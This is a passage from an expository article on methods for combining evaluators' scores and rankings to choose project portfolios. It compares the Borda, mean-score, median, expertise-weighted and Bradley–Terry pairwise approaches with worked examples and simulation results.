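Knapsack aggregation goes down each voter's ranking, picks the projects that fit the budget, and counts one vote for each. In the recounts, projects funded under the full Borda count cost about 2% more on average than those funded under knapsack aggregation, and the most expensive ones cost 7% to 16% more. The choice of method therefore affects which projects win, but the recounts can't show which method is better because nobody knows the projects' true values.

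### Why the two simulations give different results

Böttcher and Klingebiel found a clear advantage for the Borda rule when a group could fund ten projects out of 100. Ge and colleagues used nearly the same model, but even with equal costs the two rules hardly differed. Their settings made the task much easier:

| | Innovation projects | Public projects |
|---|---|---|
| Number of candidates | 100 | 30 |
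| Share funded, with equal costs | 10% or 30% | 50% |
| True values | −5 to 5 | 1 to 30 |
| Share of the variance in one evaluator's scores that comes from error, at β = 0 | 50% | 10% |
| Mean-score portfolio as a share of the best possible, at β = 0 | 85% or 88% | Over 99% |

The perception errors are the same size in both studies, but the public projects differ about three times as much in value as the innovation projects do. An error of 5 can make an average innovation project look like the best on the list, but it moves an average public project up by only five places.

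The budget also matters, because errors that happen to raise a project's score do less harm when a group funds half the list than when it funds only the top tenth.

When Ge and colleagues made the errors four times as large, error accounted for about 64% of the variance in an evaluator's scores at β = 0. With equal costs, the Borda rule then lost less value than any other rule. With falling costs, it went from well behind the mean-score rule to ahead of it at large β. This agrees with the earlier finding that ranks help most when individual scores can be very wrong, and suggests that this benefit can outweigh the harm from multiplying points by cost.

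Neither cost pattern in the study is very realistic, however. When costs fall as value rises, a group could get the best possible portfolio by ignoring the scores and funding the cheapest projects first. Ge and colleagues also considered costs that rise in proportion to value, but did not report detailed results because the rules performed similarly. In that case every project has the same value per unit of cost, so the rankings reflect only error, and almost any portfolio that uses the whole budget is equally good. On most real lists, cost and value probably rise together only loosely, and the simulations don't cover this. They also used only one budget, equal to half the total cost.

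### What rankings can't reveal

In the example with projects P and Q, everyone agreed that P was better value for money, but the group should have funded Q. If Q had been worth 2 instead of 20, the ranking would have been the same and P would have been the right choice. Any rule that uses only this ranking and the costs treats the two cases identically.

Benadè, Procaccia and colleagues, in *Preference Elicitation For Participatory Budgeting*, measure the worst-case loss by distortion, again with each person's utilities adding up to 1. For rules that don't use chance, they find:

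- If people rank projects by value for money, distortion has no limit.
- If people rank projects by value alone, the best rule's distortion grows in proportion to the square of the number of projects.

A ranking by value at least shows that Q is worth more than P, but not whether several cheap projects would be worth more than one expensive project, so it can still mislead the group. If the rule may choose partly at random, the difference between the two kinds of ranking largely disappears, and distortion grows roughly with the square root of the number of projects for both. These results describe worst cases for groups whose members gain different amounts from each project. For a panel of experts, the main lesson is that a ranking by value for money doesn't show how large each project's benefit is.

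Other researchers treat votes as imperfect evidence about which projects are best. In *Truth-Revealing Participatory Budgeting*, Han, Ivaniuk and colleagues (2026) assume that each voter forms a positive or negative impression of every project and approves those with a positive one. They also assume that better projects are always more likely to make a positive impression. They prove that if all projects cost the same and there are enough voters, funding the projects with the most approvals almost certainly gives the best portfolio.

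When projects have different costs, even an unlimited number of voters may not be enough to find the most valuable ones. The proof uses one large project that costs the whole budget and many small ones that together fit within it. A successful project is worth 1, whatever its size, and a failure is worth nothing. In one situation, only the large project would succeed. In the other, every project would succeed, but the small ones impress voters less. In both situations, 60% of voters approve the large project and 40% approve each small one.

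The votes are the same in both situations, but the best portfolio is different. Funding the small projects yields nothing in the first situation, and funding the large one misses nearly all the available value in the second. With enough small projects, no voting rule can guarantee more than about half of the best possible value, even if it chooses at random between the two portfolios.

Han and colleagues also simulated elections in which the most expensive project could cost five times as much as the cheapest. No rule can guarantee more than about 57% of the best possible value at that ratio, but the rules they tested did substantially better on average. Performance generally fell as costs became more unequal.

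### Combining the votes of two panels

Funding in order of points has another weakness when costs differ. In *Epistemic Selection of Costly Alternatives*, Rey and Endriss (2023) asked which participatory budgeting rules are maximum-likelihood estimators for some pattern of errors. They used Conitzer and Sandholm's condition that if a rule selects the same portfolio for two separate panels, it must also select that portfolio when their votes are combined.

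Rey and Endriss show that the most widely used rule, which funds projects in order of approvals and skips any that don't fit, breaks this condition. Their example uses yes-or-no votes, but the rule can also break the condition with Borda points. Suppose the budget is 4 and there are two panels of three evaluators. In the first panel, two evaluators rank the projects X, Z, Y and one ranks them Z, X, Y. In the second, two rank them Y, Z, X and one ranks them Z, Y, X.

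| Project | Cost | Points from panel 1 | Points from panel 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Y | 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Z | 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Panel 1 funds X, skips Z because it no longer fits the budget, and then funds Y, which all three evaluators ranked last. Panel 2 funds Y, skips Z and funds X. Both panels choose X and Y, but if they combine their points, Z comes first, and funding it leaves too little money for anything else. So when costs differ, funding projects in order of Borda points is not a maximum-likelihood estimator for any pattern of independent, identically distributed errors.

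Multiplying points by cost passes this test, because a portfolio's combined score is the sum of its scores from the two panels. In this example, both panels and the combined vote choose Z. But a rule can pass the test without being a maximum-likelihood estimator, and the test doesn't measure how much value the group gets. In the falling-cost example, the method that lost the best project passes the test, and the one that kept it fails.

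Mean scores avoid both the arbitrary scale and the missing information about size. If errors average zero, mean scores approach the projects' true values as the panel grows, and a computer can then find the best portfolio whatever the costs. When a small panel makes large errors, its mean scores may be far from the true values. In the simulations, the Borda rule caught up with mean scores under those conditions, even with its points multiplied by cost.

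## Do other aggregation rules beat both?

The mean-score rule and the Borda rule give every evaluator the same influence on every project, even projects the evaluator hardly understands. A group can do better if it knows which evaluators understand which projects. If it doesn't know, it can still limit the effect of extreme scores or ask evaluators to compare projects in pairs.

### Weighting scores by expertise

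Suppose three evaluators have perception errors of 1, 2 and 4 on a project. Instead of averaging their scores equally, the group can give each score a weight zⱼ, with the weights adding up to 1. If the errors are independent:

Variance of the weighted average = Σⱼ zⱼ²σⱼ²

Moving a little weight from one evaluator to another lowers this variance if the first has the larger zⱼσⱼ². At the minimum, zⱼσⱼ² is therefore the same for every evaluator, so each weight is proportional to 1/σⱼ². Ge and colleagues call this the minimum-variance rule.

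If three evaluators' errors have standard deviations of 1, 2 and 4, their weights are in the ratio 16:4:1, or 76%, 19% and 5%. The weighted average's error has a standard deviation of 0.87, compared with 1.53 for the ordinary mean. For the best evaluator's score alone it is 1, so the other two scores still help a little.

Delegation gives all the weight to the evaluator whose expertise is closest to the project. This discards the information in the other scores, but the group only needs to know who is closest, not how large anyone's errors are.

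### The best spread of expertise

Delegation works well only if every project has an evaluator close to it. Project types in the simulations run from 0 to 10. Three evaluators can cover this range if each is in the middle of one third of it, at 1.67, 5 and 8.33. No project is then more than 1.67 away from an evaluator.

This arrangement has a knowledge breadth (β) of 10/3, or about 3.3. For N evaluators, the best β is 5 − 5/N, which gives 4 for a panel of five and 4.3 for a panel of seven. A panel can also be too broad. With three evaluators and a β above 10, the central evaluator is the closest to every project, so the other two never judge anything.

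The table gives approximate portfolio values for the innovation simulation, calculated from the model's definitions. Three evaluators choose 10 of 100 projects, and the best possible portfolio is worth about 45.

| How the group chooses | β = 0 | β = 10/3 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-score rule | 38 | 35 | 32 |
| Borda rule | 38 to 40 | more than 35 | more than 32 |
| Delegation | 30 | 42 | 39 |
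| Minimum variance | 38 | 42 | 41 |

At the best breadth, delegation and minimum variance both secure over 90% of the possible value, while the mean-score rule secures less than 80%.

Neither delegation nor minimum variance is the best choice at β = 0. Delegation then relies on a single evaluator's scores and loses the benefit of averaging. Minimum variance weights everyone equally, which makes it the same as the mean-score rule, and the Borda rule beats that in this setting. The minimum-variance weights account for differences between evaluators, but not for projects that everyone finds hard to judge. To correct for those as well, the group would have to shrink uncertain scores towards the average of the list.

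In Ge and colleagues' simulations of public projects, minimum variance performed best and delegation was a close second. This was true for three and nine evaluators, for equal and falling costs, and when errors were four times as large. But with equal costs and errors of normal size, the gain over mean scores was tiny because the mean-score portfolio was already worth about 99% of the maximum.

### When the group picks the wrong experts

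Böttcher and Klingebiel tested how well delegation works when the group sometimes sends a project to the wrong evaluator. With probability r, the project goes to an evaluator chosen at random. A random choice still picks the best evaluator one time in three, so at r = 0.2 about 87% of projects reach the best evaluator.

Even that error rate removes delegation's clear advantage over the Borda rule when the budget is small. In an approximate calculation for β = 10/3, the value of the delegation portfolio falls from about 42 to 37, although only 13 of the 100 projects go to the wrong evaluator. Those 13 take nearly three of the ten funded places because large errors produce many of the highest scores. With money for 30 projects, mistakes in delegation matter less.

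Such mistakes are likely with innovation projects, which often don't fit neatly into anyone's existing field. Böttcher and Klingebiel suggest that this is one reason academic journals and grant agencies ask several reviewers instead of one.

Minimum variance looks safer in Ge and colleagues' tests. In their version, r is the probability that the group gives a project's scores equal weights instead of the correct ones. At worst, the rule therefore becomes the mean-score rule, and they conclude that it never does worse than the mean-score rule.

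But that conclusion holds only for a group that falls back on equal weights when it is unsure. A group that is confident but wrong can do much worse. Suppose it confuses the best and worst evaluators in the example with errors of 1, 2 and 4. The table shows the standard deviation of the error in the combined score:

| Weights | Correct | Best and worst evaluators confused |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (mean-score rule) | 1.53 | 1.53 |
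| Proportional to 1/σ | 0.99 | 2.36 |
| Proportional to 1/σ² (minimum variance) | 0.87 | 3.07 |
| All on one evaluator (delegation) | 1.00 | 4.00 |

Weights proportional to 1/σ are a reasonable compromise for a group that has only a rough idea of who knows what. They lose little accuracy if that idea is right and do less harm if it is wrong.

Both expertise rules also require evaluators to disclose how much they know about each field and to accept that their opinion will sometimes count for little or nothing. A panel of colleagues may agree to this, but communities that would gain or lose from a project have less reason to, since another group's technical knowledge doesn't entitle it to decide for them.

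### Ignoring extreme scores

If nobody knows who the experts are, the group can still reduce the influence of unusual scores. Suppose five evaluators give a project 2, 4, 5, 8 and 20, for a mean of 7.8. Ge and colleagues tested three alternatives to the mean:

- **Median:** take the middle score, which is 5.
- **Trimmed mean:** drop the same number of scores from each end and average the rest. Without the 2 and the 20, the result is 5.7.
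- **Winsorized mean:** replace the scores at each end with the nearest remaining score. The 2 becomes a 4 and the 20 becomes an 8, so the result is 5.8.

With three evaluators and one score dropped or replaced at each end, all three methods give the middle score.

In the four-project case from the first section, the medians are 8 for A, 8 for B, 5 for C and 4 for D. The group funds A and B, as it does under the Borda rule. But the median ranks D last, while the Borda rule ranks it ahead of C. With three evaluators, no single evaluator can move the median outside the range of the other two scores.

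The median is less precise than the mean when errors are normal and everyone is equally accurate. With three scores, its variance is about 35% larger. Böttcher and Klingebiel liken ranking to the median because both are usually less precise than an average but less sensitive to outliers.

The comparison has limits, because ranks also help with projects that everyone finds hard to judge, and the median doesn't. In the earlier example with the familiar project X and the unfamiliar, less valuable project Y, Y finishes ahead 8% of the time under the mean-score rule, 3% under the Borda rule and 12% under the median. The median's rate is highest because two scores above X's value of 4 are enough to put Y ahead, however low the third is.

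The median does better than the mean when at least one evaluator understands the project. Suppose a specialist judges it perfectly and the other two evaluators' perception errors have a standard deviation of 5. Half the time, their scores fall on opposite sides of the true value, so the median is the specialist's score, which is exactly right. Overall, the median's error has a standard deviation of 2.1, compared with 2.4 for the mean.

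In the innovation simulation, a portfolio of ten projects chosen by median score would be worth about 36 at β = 0, 37 at β = 10/3 and 34 at β = 5. It is worth less than the mean-score portfolio at β = 0, which is worth 38, but overtakes it as the panel's expertise becomes broader. At the two broader settings, it is worth much less than the minimum-variance portfolio.

Ge and colleagues found a similar pattern for public projects. The mean-score rule lost value steadily as knowledge breadth increased, while the median with three evaluators did best at an intermediate breadth. They recommend the mean or the median for groups that can't identify their experts, depending on how much the evaluators' expertise varies.

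The Borda rule should beat the median on a panel with identical expertise, since its portfolio is worth at least as much as the mean-score portfolio. The comparison is less clear on broader panels, because Böttcher and Klingebiel didn't test the median, and Ge and colleagues studied an easier task in which the rules differed little.

The median has some practical advantages over ranks. It uses the same scores as the mean and is also an estimate of value, so a group can use it directly when projects have different costs. A project's median also doesn't change when someone adds a hopeless project to the list. But the median needs several independent scores for each project, and it gives little weight to a lone evaluator who has noticed something the others missed. If D were really worth 15, its median of 4 would give no sign of it. On larger panels, a trimmed mean uses more of the scores while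 still removing the most extreme ones.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Some groups find it hard to put a number on a project's long-term value, and even harder to rank a hundred projects. Evaluators can instead compare two projects at a time. The Bradley–Terry model turns these comparisons into a single order. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo proposed it in 1929 to analyse tournaments, and the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry reintroduced it in 1952.

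Each project i has a strength πᵢ, which determines how likely it is to win a comparison:

Chance that project i beats project k = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πₖ)

A project with a strength of 3 should beat one with a strength of 1 in 75% of comparisons. To estimate the strengths, a computer adjusts them until every project's expected number of wins equals its actual number. These are the strengths that make the observed results most probable. If a project wins every comparison, its estimated strength grows without limit.

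The model is most useful when some pairs of projects haven't been compared. Unlike a simple count of wins, it treats beating a strong project as better evidence than beating a weak one.

If evaluators compare every pair of projects equally often, ranking the projects by strength gives the same order as ranking them by total wins, because a stronger project can expect more wins against every rival. Borda points are also win totals. So if each evaluator compares every pair, says only which project is better, and answers consistently, the group will get the Borda order again.

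### Adding confidence to comparisons

*Efficient Portfolio Selection through Preference Aggregation with Quicksort and the Bradley–Terry Model* gets more out of each comparison by asking how confident the evaluator is. Each evaluator gives a win probability, which is the chance that one project is truly better than the other. In the simulations, the computer calculates it from the evaluator's scores and perception errors for the two projects:

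Win probability of project i over project k = Φ((vᵢ − vₖ) / √(σᵢ² + σₖ²))

The group then averages these probabilities over its evaluators. If an evaluator scores one project 5 higher than another, with perception errors of 1 on both, the win probability is over 99.9%. With errors of 10, it is 64%, so an evaluator who knows little about the projects has less effect on the average.

Averaging win probabilities also limits the influence of extreme opinions. If one evaluator gives project 1 a 98% chance of being better than project 2 and the other two give it 20%, the average is 46% and the group prefers project 2. But win probabilities keep some information that is lost in ranks. If one evaluator gives project 1 an 80% chance and another gives it 46%, the average is 63%, which favors project 1. Under the Borda count, each project would get one win and they would tie.

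The simulations tested four ways of using these probabilities to choose 15 public projects out of 30, with equal costs and three evaluators:

- **Full Bradley–Terry** compares every pair.
- **Quicksort** picks one project as a pivot and compares all the others with it. This splits the list into better and worse projects, and the method repeats the process within each part until the whole list is in order.
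- **Two-phase Quicksort** uses the Quicksort order as a starting point. It then compares each project with its neighbours on the list, and the last with the first, and fits the Bradley–Terry model to those results.
- **Two-phase Bradley–Terry** starts from a random order, compares neighbours, estimates the strengths, and then repeats the neighbour comparisons in the new order.

| Method | Pairs compared | Result against the mean-score and Borda rules |
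|---|---|---|
| Full Bradley–Terry | 435 | Beats both |
| Quicksort | 193 to 265 | Beats both |
| Two-phase Quicksort | 194 to 266 | Beats both |
| Two-phase Bradley–Terry | About 58 | Loses to both up to a β of about 5.5 |

The three winning methods have their greatest advantage at large β, but the mean-score rule already does so well on this task that no rule could beat it by more than about 4%, even at β = 10.

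The methods ranked in a similar order with 15 and 30 evaluators. The order also didn't change when evaluators had to choose from 11 set probabilities, such as 0.1, 0.2 or 0.99, which would be more practical for real people. With these set probabilities, the final Bradley–Terry step in two-phase Quicksort made a substantial difference, although it had mattered little with exact probabilities.

### What explains the improvement?

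These methods may do better because they use information about each evaluator's perception errors, rather than because they compare projects in pairs. Full Bradley–Terry ranks projects by their total average win probability, so it is in effect a Borda count with fractional wins. Its whole advantage over the ordinary Borda count comes from the win probabilities, which depend on those errors. Neither the mean-score rule nor the Borda rule uses that information.

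The simulations compared the new methods only with the mean-score and Borda rules, so it remains unclear whether averaging win probabilities is better than weighting scores. A fairer test would include minimum variance and delegation, which, like the new methods, use knowledge of expertise.

The methods also assume that evaluators know how accurate they are. An overconfident evaluator would give win probabilities close to 0 or 1 and regain most of the influence that the formula is supposed to remove. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) offers a possible solution, a Bradley–Terry model that estimates both the evaluators' reliability and the items' quality from the comparisons themselves. One reliability estimate per person would not be enough for a panel of specialists, though, because their accuracy varies by field.

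### How much work do comparisons save?

Quicksort needs roughly half as many comparisons as comparing every pair, and the two-phase Bradley–Terry method needs less than a seventh. Under the mean-score or Borda rule, an evaluator can score each of the 30 projects once and let a computer work out any ranking. Even the pairwise method with the fewest comparisons needs about twice as many judgements as that, and it selects worse portfolios on most panels.

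However, the figures for Quicksort are probably too high. In the published algorithm, the list starts in order of true value and the last project serves as the pivot. Nearly all the other projects are then worse than the pivot, so each round of comparisons barely splits the list. If the group shuffled the list first, Quicksort would need about 128 comparisons on average.

Sorting also works fairly well when some comparisons are wrong. Maystre and Grossglauser's *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning* gives favourable guarantees for Quicksort when comparison outcomes follow the Bradley–Terry model. But the choice of pairs can still affect the order. Suppose an evaluator scores three projects 1, 3.5 and 4, with perception errors of 3, 0.1 and 3. Compared directly, the third project has a 57% chance of being better than the second. If the evaluator compares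 both only with the first project, the second looks stronger, because it has an 80% chance of beating the first and the third has a 76% chance.

A group can save effort by using earlier results to choose which pair of projects to compare next. In simulations, *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) found that picking the pairs whose outcome is most uncertain works clearly better than picking pairs at random. But choosing a portfolio doesn't require ranking the projects that are certain to win or lose funding. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, therefore focus on projects near the budget cutoff. Their method typically starts with quick thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and moves on to comparisons once the main contenders are clear.

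Comparisons may also work better than the simulations suggest, because people may find them easier than scoring. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports online experiments in which pairwise judgements contained less error than scores on a variety of tasks and were typically faster to make, although each usually carried less information. The portfolio simulations miss this possible benefit because they calculate every comparison from the same scores that the mean-score rule uses.

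Which method estimates values more accurately then depends on how much more error the scores contain. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that when both methods use the same large number of judgements, the length of the list doesn't affect which is more accurate. So a long list is not in itself a reason to replace scores with comparisons. To see which judgements are more reliable, a group could run a small trial with projects whose results it already knows, asking evaluators to score some and compare others.

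## What if evaluators score differently or see only some projects?

So far we have assumed that a score of 7 means the same thing to every evaluator and that every evaluator judges every project. Both assumptions often fail on real panels. Some people rarely give more than a 5, and some use the whole scale while others stay near the middle. A foundation with hundreds of applications can't ask anyone to read them all.

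### Harsh evaluators and wide ranges

Suppose three evaluators score projects A, B and C from 0 to 10, and there is money for one.

| Project | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4.33 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 9 | 5.67 |

Two of the three evaluators think A is the best project, but the mean-score rule funds C because evaluator 3 puts four points between neighbouring projects and the others put only one. All three evaluators are equally generous, giving an average score of 5.

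A harsh evaluator has no such effect here. If evaluator 1 gave 3, 2 and 1 instead of 6, 5 and 4, every mean would fall by 1 and C would still win.

To see this in general, suppose evaluator j perceives a value of vᵢⱼ but reports aⱼ × vᵢⱼ + bⱼ. A harsh evaluator has a low bⱼ, and one who uses a wide range has a high aⱼ. Then:

Mean score of project i = average of bⱼ + (1/N) × Σⱼ aⱼvᵢⱼ

The average of bⱼ is the same for every project, so it doesn't affect the order. But aⱼ acts as a weight, and unlike the weights in the previous section, it may have nothing to do with expertise. If one of three equally accurate evaluators spreads scores three times as widely as the others, that evaluator has 60% of the influence and the others have 20% each. The panel is then only as accurate as 2.3 evaluators with equal influence. If the spread is ten times as wide, the panel is only as accurate as 1.4.

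Ranks remove both differences. In the example, A gets 4 Borda points, B gets 3 and C gets 2. Ranks also remove any other distortion that doesn't change how an evaluator orders the projects, such as a habit of saving 9 and 10 for exceptional projects.

A narrow range of scores can be informative, though. An evaluator who knows little about a field may sensibly keep every score near the middle, but ranking gives that evaluator as much influence as an expert.

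A wide range of scores can also be a sign of large errors. In the innovation simulation at β = 5, the two outer evaluators' scores have a standard deviation of about 6.5, compared with 4.1 for the central evaluator's. All three judge the same projects, so the extra spread comes from error. Rescaling everyone's scores to the same range would then reduce the influence of the less accurate evaluators.

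### Three ways to rescale scores

A group can equalise ranges without discarding the gaps between scores. Ge and colleagues tested three methods. Each rescales one evaluator's whole list before the group adds up the results:

- **Z-scores** subtract the evaluator's average from each score and divide by the standard deviation of that evaluator's scores.
- **Min-max scaling** subtracts the evaluator's lowest score and divides by the distance between the lowest and the highest. The evaluator's worst project gets 0 and the best gets 1.
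- **Standard-deviation scaling** divides by the standard deviation without subtracting anything.

These are the totals for the four-project case from the first section, in which evaluator 3 gave D a 20:

| Project | Mean score | Borda points | Z-scores | Min-max | Standard-deviation scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.00 | 7 | 1.46 | 1.97 | 9.00 |
| B | 7.67 | 6 | 1.25 | 1.87 | 8.79 |
| C | 5.33 | 2 | −1.68 | 0.70 | 5.86 |
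| D | 9.00 | 3 | −1.02 | 1.00 | 6.53 |

All three methods fund A and B, as the Borda rule does. When everyone scores every project, z-scores and standard-deviation scaling always produce the same order, because their totals differ by the same amount for every project (7.55 in this example).

Rescaling limits extreme scores much less than ranking does when the list is longer. An evaluator's highest possible z-score for n projects is √(n − 1), which is 1.73 for four projects but almost 10 for a hundred. Borda points converted to z-scores never exceed 1.73, however long the list.

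Min-max scaling has a different weakness, because an evaluator's highest and lowest scores alone set the scale. Evaluator 3 gave D a 20, which puts that evaluator's scaled scores for A, B and C between 0 and 0.13, so evaluator 3 barely affects how those three compare.

### Why z-scores left money unspent

In the public-project simulation with falling costs, z-scores produced portfolios worth only 189 to 191 out of a possible 420. As with Borda points, Ge and colleagues based the z-scores on value per unit of cost and multiplied the totals by cost, so a project with below-average value per unit of cost usually has a negative total. Including it would lower the portfolio's score, so the computer leaves it out even when there is plenty of money.

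Ge and colleagues explain that about half of all z-scores are negative. With falling costs the share is larger, because a few cheap and valuable projects pull the average up. If everyone judges the projects correctly, the average value per unit of cost is 48.5. The ratio is 465 for project 30, 53 for project 24 and 45 for project 23, so the group funds only projects 24 to 30. Together these are worth 189 and use 1.8 of the budget of 15. The simulated result is almost the same, so the evaluators' errors can have contributed little to it.

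Multiplying a project's z-score by its cost gives:

(value − 48.5 × cost) / standard deviation

In effect, z-scoring subtracts 48.5 from each project's value for every unit of its cost, although the group gains nothing from unspent money. Standard-deviation scaling doesn't subtract this amount, and it did better than z-scores in every setting.

The poor result therefore comes from how the simulation fills the knapsack. If the group funded projects in order of their z-score totals until the money ran out, correct scores would produce the best portfolio, worth 420. Negative totals don't matter when a group funds a fixed number of projects.

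### When each evaluator sees only some projects

Harshness no longer cancels out when evaluators see different projects. Suppose there is money for three of six projects. Evaluators 1 and 2 see A, B and C, and evaluators 3 and 4 see D, E and F. Everyone judges the projects correctly, but evaluator 1 takes 7 off every score.

| Project | True value | Scores | Mean score | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
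| A | 9 | 2 and 9 | 5.5 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 1 and 8 | 4.5 | 2 |
| C | 7 | 0 and 7 | 3.5 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 6 and 6 | 6.0 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 5 and 5 | 5.0 | 2 |
| F | 4 | 4 and 4 | 4.0 | 0 |

The best portfolio is A, B and C, worth 24. The mean-score rule selects D, A and E, worth 20, because one harsh evaluator lowers the mean scores of the whole strong batch.

Harsh scoring does not affect the Borda rule, but the rule still misses project C. C gets no points because it was the weakest in a strong batch, although it is better than anything in the other batch. The rule funds A and D and draws lots between B and E, so its portfolio is worth 23 or 20. Adding evaluators to each batch would reduce the effect of the harsh scores on the mean, but C would still come last on every list.

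Rescaling doesn't solve this problem, because an evaluator's scores can be low either because the evaluator is harsh or because the batch of projects is weak. Subtracting the evaluator's average treats both cases alike.

Mixing the batches helps, but a project's points still depend partly on luck. Suppose each evaluator gets a random batch of ten projects from a very long list, and one project is better than 80% of the list while another is better than 90%. If different evaluators judge the two, the weaker project will get more points 17% of the time and the same number 23% of the time, even if both evaluators judge perfectly. This luck averages out over several evaluators, but only if each has a different batch.

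Teachers of large online courses face the same problem when each student ranks only a batch of other students' exam papers. *Aggregating partial rankings with applications to peer grading* (2014) adds up Borda points across these partial rankings, and also looks for ways to form batches that would reveal the complete order with certainty. Any two exam papers might be neighbours in the true order, so certainty requires every pair to appear together in some batch. With 100 exam papers there are 4,950 pairs, and a batch of ten contains 45, so at least 110 batches are needed. *How effective can simple ordinal peer grading be?* (2016) instead assumes that batches are formed at random, and calculates what share of pairs a rule can be expected to order correctly.

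### Can scores help when nobody knows the scales?

Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove that scores can still add something to the rankings even if each evaluator may distort the scale in any way that keeps the order.

In the simplest case, there are two projects and two evaluators, each randomly assigned a different project to score. A ranking of one project contains no information, so a group that uses only ranks has to choose at random. Choosing the project with the higher score may be no better. If one evaluator's scores are always above the other's, the group will pick whichever project that evaluator scored.

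Wang and Shah's solution is to choose the project with the higher score more often, but not always, and to do so more often when the gap is large. If the gap between the scores is g, one version of the rule is:

Chance of choosing the project with the higher score = ½ × (1 + g/(1 + g))

Suppose the better project is worth 0.8 and the other 0.2. One evaluator reports true values and the other adds 1.

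| Who scores the better project | Its score | The other project's score | Chance of choosing the better project |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accurate evaluator | 0.8 | 1.2 | 36% |
| The generous evaluator | 1.8 | 0.2 | 81% |

Both assignments are equally likely, so the rule is right 58% of the time. It beats a coin toss because the gap between the scores is larger when the better project has the higher score. Either evaluator would give the better project a higher score than the worse one, so the gap is wider when the generous evaluator gets the better project and narrower when the other evaluator does. This holds for any two projects and any two scales that give better projects higher scores.

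The improvement depends on the random choice. Wang and Shah prove that a rule cannot beat a coin toss in every case if it always makes the same decision from the same scores. They also prove that the mean and the median can fail to beat a coin toss however many evaluators score each project. The result therefore supports keeping the scores, but not averaging them.

The rule's accuracy also depends on assigning projects to evaluators at random, whereas organisers usually match projects to expertise. If they always sent the better project to the accurate evaluator, the rule would be right only 36% of the time.

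For longer lists, Wang and Shah assume that each evaluator scores two projects and orders them correctly, and that some pairs have no evaluator. Their method keeps every comparison that follows from the rankings, and uses scores only to order neighbouring projects when the rankings don't determine their order. If all true orders are equally likely, this method has a better chance of finding the exact order than any method that uses only rankings. In their simulations, this advantage shrank as lists grew longer.

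This protection makes the rule less accurate than choosing the higher score when evaluators report true values. In another simulation, the true values of two projects were random numbers between 0 and 1. When both evaluators reported true values, the rule chose the more valuable project just over 60% of the time, while choosing the higher score would always have been right. When one evaluator added 1 to every score, the rule was right about 55% of the time. A group with good reason to think its evaluators use similar scales would lose a lot of accuracy by guarding against every possible distortion.

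### Batches of ten

Böttcher and Klingebiel tested batches of projects because people may not be able to compare 100 reliably. They note that people in some experiments could rank about 30 sports teams without apparent difficulty, while people in others struggled with eight crowdfunding projects.

In their simulation, 30 evaluators each see a batch of ten projects out of 100, so each project still gets three evaluations on average. The group funds ten projects. They formed the batches either at random or by expertise. To match expertise, they sorted the projects by type and the evaluators by field, then gave the first ten projects to the first three evaluators, and so on.

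Averaging narrowed its gap with ranking in both versions, at least when knowledge breadth was low. Precise scores almost never tie, but three rankings of ten projects allow only 28 totals, from 0 to 27, so many projects tie and the group often has to draw lots.

With expertise matching, three evaluators share each batch, which limits ranks further in a way that better evaluators can't fix. If all the evaluators judged perfectly, the best project in every batch would get 27 points and the group would fund the ten batch winners. These are worth 4.1 each on average, so the portfolio would be worth about 41. With perfect scores, the group would fund the ten best projects on the whole list, worth about 45 in total.

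This also explains why portfolio value fell less under the Borda rule than under the others when Böttcher and Klingebiel let each group of evaluators fund one project from its own batch. Decentralising decisions this way usually reduced portfolio value, but the Borda rule would mostly have chosen the batch winners anyway.

The simulation has no systematically harsh or generous evaluators, so it leaves out the main danger of averaging scores when each evaluator sees only some projects. At β = 0, the random error in a single score has a standard deviation of about 2.9 on average. If harshness varied by the same amount between evaluators, the error variance of a mean score would double, but each evaluator's ranking would not change. The finding that averaging improves relative to ranking therefore applies best to evaluators who share a clear scale, such as expected profit.

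### When strong projects mostly meet strong ones

Random batches at least give every project a similar mix of rivals. Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, simulated batches that don't. They divided lists of 100 to 500 items into a stronger and a weaker half. Each evaluator ranked three to five items, and 80% of the evaluators saw items from only one half.

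The Borda count put 32% to 37% of all pairs in the wrong order, compared with 50% for a random order. Data were plentiful, with 10,000 evaluators for a list of 100 items. Zhang and Chen explain that an item's points mainly reflected how often it beat its usual rivals, rather than its place on the whole list.

Suppose all judgements are correct and the group ranks items by the share of comparisons they win. The weakest item in the strong half loses every comparison within its half and wins half of its comparisons in mixed batches, so it wins 10% overall. The strongest item in the weak half wins 90%. This effect puts about 20% of all pairs in the wrong order.

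The remaining errors in the simulation must have other causes. One may be that some items were up to about three times as likely as others to appear in a batch. If a group adds up points without dividing by the number of evaluations, an item's total rises just because it appears more often.

Other methods did much better with the same rankings. The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to longer rankings and so gives more credit for beating strong rivals. When the simulated evaluators' errors followed this model, it put only 1% to 2% of pairs in the wrong order. Zhang and Chen's own method, like the Kemeny rule, looks for the order that contradicts the fewest pairwise judgements. It got 3% to 6% of pairs wrong when errors followed the Plackett–Luce model, but did better than Plackett–Luce when they followed other patterns.

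Something similar happens in professional tennis, where the best players keep meeting each other in the late rounds. Only 7% of pairs of players met in men's matches from 2000 to 2018. A Borda-type count ranked David Ferrer fourth, ahead of Andy Murray, which Zhang and Chen consider implausible. A funder could create the same imbalance by sending promising proposals to one group of evaluators and doubtful ones to another, then adding up the points from both.

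### Applicants who rank each other's telescope proposals

Astronomers have tried partial rankings because their committees became overloaded. At the European Southern Observatory, a reviewer typically had to assess more than 70 proposals, according to *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020). In distributed peer review, every applicant reviews a few of the other applications, so the number of reviewers grows with the number of proposals.

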